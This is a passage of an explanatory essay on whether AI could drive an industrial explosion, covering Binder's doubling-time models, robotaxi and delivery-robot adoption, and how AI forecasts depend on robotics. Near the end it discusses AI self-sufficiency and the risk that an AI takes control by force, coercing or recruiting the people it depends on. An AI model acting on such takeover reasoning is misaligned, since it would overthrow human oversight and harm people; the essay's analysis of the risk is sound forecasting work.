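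To remove people from the real tables, Binder replaces every worker with computing power, plus a share of a $30,000 robot if the work is manual. The next table shows the resulting doubling times as he adds complications one at a time. In the first column, factories run as they do now. In the second, they run day and night, as in a war, with stops for maintenance. The third is a theoretical limit in which they never stop.

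| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Day and night | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consuming nearly half the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

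Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the second and third columns. Data from other rich countries give similar results. His estimate of about a year matches Davidson and Hadshar's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the capital-to-output method to them.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up, because capital tied up in a half-built factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a single-industry economy, where

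g = σe^(−gτ).

If the growth rate without delays (σ) is 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in about 10 months when new capital starts work immediately, 14 months when it takes six months to start (τ = 0.5), and 22 months when it takes two years (τ = 2). In the table, Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is possible for a building, but most factories take one to two years.

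### Why the first doubling takes longer

These doubling times are for an economy that already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. The American economy is far from that mix. Machinery is 1.1% of its output but would need to be 17%. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Robots would be only 1.4%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest path from one mix to the other that lets people consume at least as much as they do now. Binder uses the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but utilities grow slowly because power stations need so much capital. With realistic delays and savings, utility output takes four to five years to double. In one typical case,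 the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

Robots would multiply much faster than the economy around them, so a world with millions of new robots could have hardly any more electricity than before. The number of robots would grow from almost none to about 20 million in four years and hundreds of millions in eight, which is broadly in line with Epoch's estimates based on counting parts and factories.

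In Binder's model, even if planners could take apart and reuse most of today's buildings and equipment, they would save a few months at most, because people still need much of this capital and most of the rest is housing, shops and offices. The car-plant conversions in *AI 2027* could therefore speed up production of the first robots without helping much to build the power stations that later robots would need.

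The explosion could also start small. In a simpler model, Binder has investors put a share f of each year's output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If k is the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g.

With an initial investment of 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, this takes about five years. With 0.1%, it takes only about twelve, because the automated sector soon outgrows the initial investment. A few rich companies could therefore set off an industrial explosion without the rest of society reorganising, provided they could buy the first machines and were allowed to build.

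### Testing the assumptions

Binder's calculation is conservative because it assumes that industries keep using the methods of 2017. A factory without people needs no offices, canteens or payroll staff. In a fast-growing economy, it makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out soon, because a durable machine would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. Binder also finds that many older production methods would work better, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less equipment, and robots would make workers cheap. Together, these changes cut his doubling time to between four and eight months. He is confident about removing the offices but much less confident about the other changes.

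The price of robots hardly affects the result. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy still doubles in about two years at today's working hours. Durability could matter more. Binder's $30,000 robot takes six weeks to pay for itself, so it would lose money if it wore out after a month. Musk says Tesla still has to make sure its robots don't wear out that soon.

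Forecasts of how fast robots could multiply depend most on the assumption of full automation. Binder argues that growth could still be rapid if machines couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short. This works only if people can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to go where the work is. Jones and Tonetti find a reason for caution in the history of automation. In their model, the least productive tasks limit total output, so when the two economists stop the automation of new tasks, productivity grows much more slowly, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

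How much people reinvest matters less than it seems. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder thinks that if robots removed that limit, competition between companies and countries would push investment up. Suppose two equal countries could each grow 80% a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half. After two years, the other would have about twice its output. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all these products, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that arms races have no natural limit. But then the fastest growth depends on rivalry or very ambitious projects, not on ordinary consumer demand.

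Raw materials would slow growth somewhat. Copper is among the metals most at risk, as miners already dig ore with only about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is such a small part of the economy that costlier metals barely change the doubling time.

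Energy is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. On projected 2030 costs, the doubling time would lengthen from about 11 months to 17 with a switch to nuclear power, or to 18 with a switch to solar power and four hours of battery storage. Another commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the figure for solar is too optimistic.

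Cutting-edge chips could also hold growth back. When a reader raised this, Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but admitted that he had not investigated it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Tables in dollars can generally miss such bottlenecks, because a part that is a tiny share of the cost can still stop production, as Epoch's count of gearboxes shows. Given a few years, higher prices would draw in new suppliers, so hidden bottlenecks threaten the first doubling more than later ones.

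An online forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the model assumes that a planner directs every industry towards growth from the first day, that robots can already repair machines, and that owners will adopt them. Binder says that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His calculation gives them no reason to change that prediction, but it does make it hard to argue that growth would stay at a few per cent a year even if robots could do all the work.

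## Why do working robots spread slowly, and would smarter AI change that?

Binder's growth model assumes that owners put robots to work as soon as factories make them. So far, robots have spread much more slowly, even when they worked well and did something people would pay for. Driverless taxis and pavement delivery robots don't need dexterous hands, so whatever slowed their spread could also slow the spread of humanoids with perfect hands.

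### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, started as a Google research project in 2009, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces its technology to about 2005. In the Asterisk debate, Timothy B. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. Yet the public in Phoenix could not order a driverless ride until 2020. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that by October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week.

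That is about half the company's target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026, as reported in Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next* (2025). But Waymo now plans to expand its fleet to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. If it succeeds, its fleet will double about every six months, so a slow start need not mean slow growth later.

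Starship Technologies' robot is a box on six wheels that carries groceries or lunch at walking pace. The company built its first prototype in August 2014, began commercial deliveries in the English city of Milton Keynes in 2018 and came to George Mason University in Virginia in 2019. Lee saw the robots there and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were not everywhere. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* reports that Starship had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 in 2025, so the fleet doubled about every 20 months.

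In June 2026, Starship Technologies announced it would leave American campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery. Its robots already make about a fifth of grocery deliveries in Finland but remain rare in most other countries.

### Why the last failures take longest

A robot that performs 1,000 operations a day, such as picking up a part and putting it in a tray, fails about once a day if 99.9% of them succeed. At a 99.99% success rate, it fails about once every ten days.

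The table assumes that a person needs 20 minutes to deal with each failure and works an eight-hour shift. The last column shows how many attempts in a row must succeed before engineers can be 95% confident that the robot is at least that reliable.

| Success rate | Failures per robot | Robots one person can look after | Flawless attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 a day | 2 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 a day | 24 | 3,000 |
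| 99.99% | 1 in 10 days | 240 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100 days | 2,400 | 300,000 |

A hundred robots could make 300,000 attempts in three days, so the number of attempts is not the main problem. Engineers fix the most common failures first, so the remaining ones are rarer and more varied. They also have only a tenth as many failures per attempt to learn from when a robot succeeds 99.99% of the time instead of 99.9%. Some causes of failure take time to appear however many robots are running, because robots in a warehouse in July, for example, will not encounter an icy loading bay.

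Starship says it has cut human interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths, apparently between 2018 and 2025. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes almost eight years. The distance its robots drove each year grew 45-fold over the same period, so the total number of interventions per year rose more than fivefold.

Rare failures can also come back after engineers think they have fixed them. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones or past closure signs in 13 incidents, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway driving, recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software, and returned to freeways at the end of July. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November, after more of them had entered construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after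 they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state's motor vehicle department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo has had similar trouble with stopped school buses. Most of the violations that federal investigators are examining happened after the company said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Overall, though, Waymo says its cars have 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do, as cited in Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

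How reliable a robot has to be depends on how much harm its failures do. If a worker paid $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on each failure, a robot that is 99.9% reliable and fails once a day costs $10 a day in the worker's time, which most factories could afford. If each failure also stopped a production line that earned $100 a minute, the cost would rise to about $2,000 a day. A car that fails on a freeway can kill someone. The reliability required of self-driving taxis is therefore too strict a standard for robots that sort metal brackets, but a fair one for robots that swing steel beams near people.

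### Repairs, margins, rules and money

Even a robot that rarely makes mistakes can wear out. Lee imagines a humanoid that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. If each repair cost $500, a year of repairs would cost $26,000, almost as much as Binder's $30,000 robot. Starship has made its robots more durable and easier to repair over several generations. Its latest ones charge wirelessly, partly to reduce wear on the charging ports. Humanoids also compete with simpler machines. Lee thinks that for most tasks, a cheaper and more durable robot can do 90% of the work if a person puts the parts next to it.

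Thin profit margins give companies less reason to deploy robots quickly. Starship says its robots deliver groceries for $3 to $4 less than couriers. By its own totals, they made about 2.5 million deliveries in 2025, or roughly three per robot per day. Even if every delivery had saved that much, the year's savings would have been $7.5 million to $10 million, compared with the more than $280 million investors had put in. An investor quoted by Starship in October 2025 called the company "already profitable", so Lee may be too pessimistic about the business, but the savings are still small.

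Waymo does not yet make a profit, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter were without a passenger. Remote staff helped the cars about four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. Waymo also needs people to clean the cars and plug them in. If a general-purpose robot paid for itself in six weeks, as Binder calculates, it would be a far better business than Waymo's, and its owners could put up with frequent repairs.

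Regulation has held back both robotaxis and delivery robots in some places. Mawakana said in 2025 that Waymo could just start driving in some cities but would need more groundwork in others, such as Washington. *שליחות קטלנית 2026* (וולמן, 2026) reports that San Francisco has restricted delivery robots and Toronto has taken them off its pavements, while they are popular in China, Japan and South Korea.

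Money now seems to be a smaller obstacle for Waymo, which raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed $5 billion in 2026. Its Jaguars retail from $57,000, so 16,000 more would cost about $900 million before sensors and computers. Newcomers have to pay for more than cars. Uber plans to spend $10 billion to have 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. That is $5 million per robotaxi, so most of the money must be going to something other than the vehicles.

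### If robots could correct their own failures

When a Waymo car's software can't handle a situation, the car usually stops and signals a person for help. That works when problems come one at a time. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many froze instead, and the remote staff could not keep up. GSMinfo reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 cars manually.

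An AI that could notice and correct its own failures would need much less help. If a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time and fixes nine out of ten failures itself, a person has to step in about once in ten days, as often as for a robot that succeeds 99.99% of the time without fixing its failures. Engineers would no longer have to foresee nearly every cause of failure, which is much of the reason the work takes so long. A capable AI could also replace the remote staff, and a company could run thousands of extra copies of it during a blackout if the mobile network still worked.

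However, the robot has to notice the failure while it can still put things right, since it can pick up a dropped bracket but can't mend a cracked windscreen. In some of Waymo's freeway incidents, the software did not recognise the construction zone, so nothing prompted it to request help. An AI that better understood what cones and police cars mean might avoid that mistake. Other remedies need hardly any intelligence. When a Starship robot breaks down in the middle of a street, a simple back-up computer gets it to the other side.

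Smarter AI would help with mistakes and supervision sooner than with repairs. An AI might detect from the sound that a robot's elbow motor is wearing out and order a replacement in time, but a person or another robot would still have to fit it.

### Lee's forecast and the chip factories

Lee expects that once there is a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think anyone is close to such a prototype.

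His forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds. Growing from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes nearly 17 doublings. The number of robots would have to double about every seven months to get there in ten years, or about every 14 months to get there in twenty. At the rate Starship's fleet has grown, it would take more than 27 years. Lee admits that he can't say exactly why Starship has not grown faster, so it is hard to know whether humanoids would have the same problem.

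Ajeya Cotra asks whether forecasters could simply extend the trend once factories were doubling their output of good humanoids each year. Lee agrees that costs would then fall predictably but says reliability and ease of repair would not improve predictably. Ten years ago, people tried to extrapolate how long Waymo would take to get from 99% to 99.99% reliability, and it proved very hard.

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Those people would be spread across many places, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person on site. This is a good argument that the economy would still need people, but a weaker one against rapid growth. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably.

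Chip factories also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled workers have not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. An AI that had read every textbook would still lack that knowledge.

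Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI decades sooner than Lee does, replies that companies would train AI on these tasks because automating them is valuable. The incentive is strong, since AI companies already want more advanced chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can supply. She adds that AI with more general abilities would learn unfamiliar tasks faster. It could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

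Lee is not sure that automation would relieve this shortage. He suspects that the routine work is already automated and that factories keep people mainly to fix the machines. If the difficulty is moving expertise from Taiwan to America, robots that carry and press things won't solve it. Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that the thousands of suppliers further up the supply chain may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of that work.

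Lee's thought experiment shows how valuable the knowledge is, but it exaggerates how hard it would be to pass on. In practice the experts would still be there, and an AI could spend years watching them, recording each fault and asking why they changed a setting. But the factories' owners guard their methods closely and would have to allow this. An AI learning by trial and error would also have to wait for chips to go through the production line to learn whether some changes had worked. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could run a chip factory within months, unless the training had begun long before.

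### Does adoption always take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper that Second Thoughts quotes at length, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor generalise from such precedents. They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Developers also need to see how people use a product before they can improve the underlying technology, so they cannot finish the early work in a laboratory before anyone uses the product.

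They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human in about three hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, and that driving supplied better data. But each round took place on real roads, and the process took more than two decades.

Some of their other evidence comes from software. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have since largely stopped writing their own code. Robots can't spread like software, though, because somebody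 has to build, deliver and maintain each one. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) makes a related objection to *AI 2027*, that solving intelligence only moves the bottleneck elsewhere, for example to paperwork, public protests or how fast factories can make robots.

Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AGI to enter the economy more like a supply of skilled workers than like cars or trains. Companies had to reorganise work around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to the job.

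The disagreement is also about when the delay would happen. Binder assumes that AGI exists and asks what would follow, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers could reach AGI without many rounds of feedback from ordinary use. If they are right, much of the slow adoption would come before AGI, and the period Binder calculates would start later.

If AGI does arrive first, Binder's stronger argument is that most companies wouldn't need to adopt robots, because in his model an industrial explosion can start from a very small automated sector. New companies could build on fenced sites with equipment designed for robots, so they wouldn't have to retrain existing workers or persuade a hospital to adopt robots. But even a few years of delay would rule out the forecasts in which robots transform industry within a year or two of AGI.

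Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is partly a recommendation. They think societies should keep people in charge of AI and limit how fast it spreads where safety is at stake, so the forecast depends partly on whether governments are willing to impose such limits.

### Would competition between states override regulation?

Binder expects regulation to slow robots down but doubts it could stop them. If one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States held back, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots. Once output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much, and Binder thinks someone would find that too tempting to refuse.

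Delivery robots fit this argument fairly well, since they have stayed popular in East Asia despite restrictions in San Francisco and Toronto. Companies also lobby governments to allow the robots. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports that British ministers let the country's streets become a "test ground" for delivery robots while Starship lobbied them.

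Waymo's freeway ban, however, is evidence that one strict regulator can affect a company everywhere, at least when the problem is a fault that all its robots share. When California acted, Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, including in more permissive states, while it worked on the software.

Taxis and deliveries also have to operate where the customers are, which gives a large market like California a lot of power over the companies that serve it. A robot factory can relocate and export its products, so competition between jurisdictions should weaken rules on factories more than rules on services. But the factory still needs power, suppliers and a port or railway, and a small country with lax rules may not have enough of any of them.

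The economic pressure would also build slowly. If electricity output first took 4.3 years to double, as in a typical case of Binder's model, a country with a two-year lead would have about 40% more electricity than an otherwise equal rival. Its output of robots and machine tools would grow much faster, so the rival might worry about falling behind militarily before it worried about falling behind economically. But governments might waive their rules before any such lead appeared, as they do in *AI 2027*.

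## How much do forecasts of transformative AI depend on robotics?

A long delay in robotics would barely affect some forecasts of powerful AI but would push others back by decades. AI research happens on computers, so AI could take it over without any robots. Explosive economic growth and AI that could survive without people both require machines that can do physical work.

### What the forecasts predict

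Definitions matter more as the predicted event gets closer. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing how they define it.

Some of the earliest dates in recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

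They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. They describe it in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their forecasting model counts only remote jobs, although the second description seems to include physical work such as plumbing. In the model, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) also takes the term to cover only cognitive tasks. TED-AI is therefore at least AGI as defined here, and could exist without useful robots.

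Lifland and colleagues extrapolated their dates from trends in AI research, such as how much faster researchers work with AI and how well AI chooses experiments. Most of their simple methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. None of these methods uses data about robots, so neither a breakthrough nor a failure in robot hands would change the dates.

Other forecasters expect the same kind of AI somewhat later. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance, and treats the time until AI has some effect on the physical world as a separate forecast. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that the "diffusion gap", the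 time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will be shorter than ten years. This gap covers only knowledge work, so it doesn't include any time needed to build robots.

Forecasts that include physical work vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These dates are hard to reconcile, since machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job. Neither question separated physical from mental work, so the answers don't show how much of the expected wait the researchers attributed to robotics.

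Economic growth is often called "explosive" when it reaches 30% a year, a rate that doubles output every 2.6 years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth at least that fast by 2040. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ even more. In the Asterisk debate, Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, has a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

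| What the forecast predicts | Does it need capable robots? | Recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); a little under 50% in 2027 (Zvi) |
| TED-AI | No | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 50% by 2034 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Growth of 30% a year | Yes, if it is to last | By 2040 (Bayesian Investor) |
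| Automation of all occupations | Yes | Median of 2116 in the 2023 survey |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes, or some replacement for them | Over 50% within 10 years (Cotra) or under 10% within 20 (Lee), both in Asterisk |

### Why an intelligence explosion might not need robots

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI takes over writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and each improved AI helps build the next using chips already in data centres.

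A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who thinks such an explosion is likely, describes how it could begin. Developers would first build AI that can do all the engineering work in AI research, perhaps within a few years. Building AI that could automate the rest of the research might then take people about five more years without AI's help, but presumably less with AI doing the engineering.

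The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, which investigated the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR guesses that AI is responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR redacted much of its evidence, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

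Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, uses simple arithmetic to show how much AI must be helping. An AI system's capabilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If both have contributed equally to past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

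Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

A company needs nine times as much research labour to triple the speed with the same computers. Cotra estimates that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers the equivalent of about ten times as much labour, because the easiest ideas have gone and further progress takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

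In the formula, an intelligence explosion still depends on the physical world because computing power counts for as much as labour. If AI provided a hundred times as much labour and the company got no new chips, algorithms would improve only ten times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would take ten thousand times the labour. An explosion that lasted a year could use existing data centres and whatever chips people made in the meantime. A longer one would need new chip factories and power stations, which people would have to build if robots could not.

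Nobody knows how long the existing chips would be enough. Alexander calls this one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast, since the feedback loop could stop for lack of computing power or speed up without any obvious limit. A delay in robotics therefore matters little if software progress alone can produce superintelligence. If software progress stalls first, reaching superintelligence depends on how fast the physical economy can make chips.

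Even if an intelligence explosion happens, it is unclear what the AI could build afterwards. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's prediction that within a year or two, a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch finds an intelligence explosion plausible once AI automates AI research. But hardly anyone has estimated how hard such technologies are to develop, a question Epoch calls the missing half of the debate.

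It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating assumptions about the AI and its machines, and working out how long development would take. It reports finding only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in size within weeks. That design assumes abundant robot labour, so it can't help predict when the robots will arrive.

Studies of this kind are usually better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Large numbers of AI engineers might have shortened that wait considerably, and Epoch wants researchers to estimate by how much.

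### When could AI do without people?

Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died. In January 2026 her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, said that self-sufficient AI might be possible within five years. AIs with the necessary skills could still fail the test. If people were still maintaining the power stations because nobody had given robots the job, the AIs might shut down before they could build replacements.

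Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. The forty-year gap between the two medians therefore comes almost entirely from a disagreement about whether robots will be good, durable and numerous enough, which Lee doubts.

Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* defines three thresholds on the path to full automation, which can apply to any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep producing at least some output without people. Today's farms are far from this. Tractors and harvesters make farmers vastly more productive, but they would sit idle without people. An industry reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows the computer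 down.

She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power stations. Writing in April 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The METR report suggests this could happen faster. She says that if the acceleration it found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

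Cotra expects the AI that emerges to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, Planned Obsolescence says, automating AI production would mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators for it to operate". She and Lee disagree mostly about that step. If the actuators must include hands that can find a loose connector by feel, someone still has to invent those hands before they can be manufactured.

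She also doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the skills. AI companies are eager to automate, face less regulation than consumer businesses, and could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. This argument is convincing for chip designers, who already use AI heavily, but less so for the mines and power grids that a self-sufficient AI would also need, where someone has to replace equipment that lasts for decades.

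The number of people AI depends on could fall sharply long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, and would like researchers to track how that number falls. The number matters for the risk that AI takes control by force, because an AI that relied on a thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them, while one that relied on a million would need the cooperation of much of an industry.

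Lee expects the number of people needed to stay high because the remaining jobs are so scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables. When Cotra asked whether a civilisation of AIs with millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people, Lee said no and suggested it might need millions or even hundreds of millions.

A shortage of robots would not prevent every danger from AI. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly seize control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that bottlenecks can also make an economy easier to harm. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Breaking one link can do great damage, even though strengthening most of them does little good. Someone could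 use an AI that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Growth while people still do some of the work

If AI does everything except the jobs that need a skilled body, how much can the economy grow? Economists usually answer with a production function, a formula for how different tasks combine into total output. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a common kind in which machines can do a fixed share of the tasks. A simplified version is

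Y = [a·Mʳ + (1 − a)·Hʳ]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output and a is the share of tasks that machines do. M is how much of each automated task gets done, and H is how much of each human task gets done. Y, M and H are all relative to today's levels, so each starts at 1.

The result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, just as extra tyres can't make up for a missing steering wheel. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = Mᵃ × H¹⁻ᵃ, and a shortage of one task lowers Y much less.

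Suppose the economy has 20 equally important tasks with the same number of workers in each. Machines take over 19 of them and do a thousand times as much of each, and people do the last one. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1. If the people who lost their jobs do nothing else,

Y = 1 / (0.95/1,000 + 0.05/1) ≈ 20.

If they all move to the last task, 20 times as much of it gets done and output rises 290-fold. The table shows results for other values of σ.

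| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if displaced workers do nothing else | Output if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 290 |
| 1 | 708 | 822 |

Binder's estimate that output could grow twentyfold if people had to do one task in 20 is the top figure in the last column. He assumes no substitution, which is very cautious, but he also assumes that workers can move freely between jobs, which is optimistic. If they could not move at all, the same economy would not grow. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, also lets people move freely by default. It warns that this could make its estimates relatively aggressive, and offers an alternative that assumes no movement.

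When σ is below 1 and workers don't switch tasks, better machines soon add little to output. In the example where σ is 0.5, making the machines another thousand times as productive raises output by only 2%. The automated tasks have become so cheap that they account for 2% of spending instead of 95%, and the rest goes to the work people still do. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Automating more tasks raises output far more. If machines did 99% of the tasks instead of 95%, output would be 91 times today's level instead of 20. In such an economy, a robot that could do some of the remaining manual work would be worth much more than a cleverer program.

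By the same arithmetic, with σ at 0.5, an infinite amount of software alone would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy. This calculation leaves out what the software might be used for, such as running robots, which would also increase the share of tasks that machines do.

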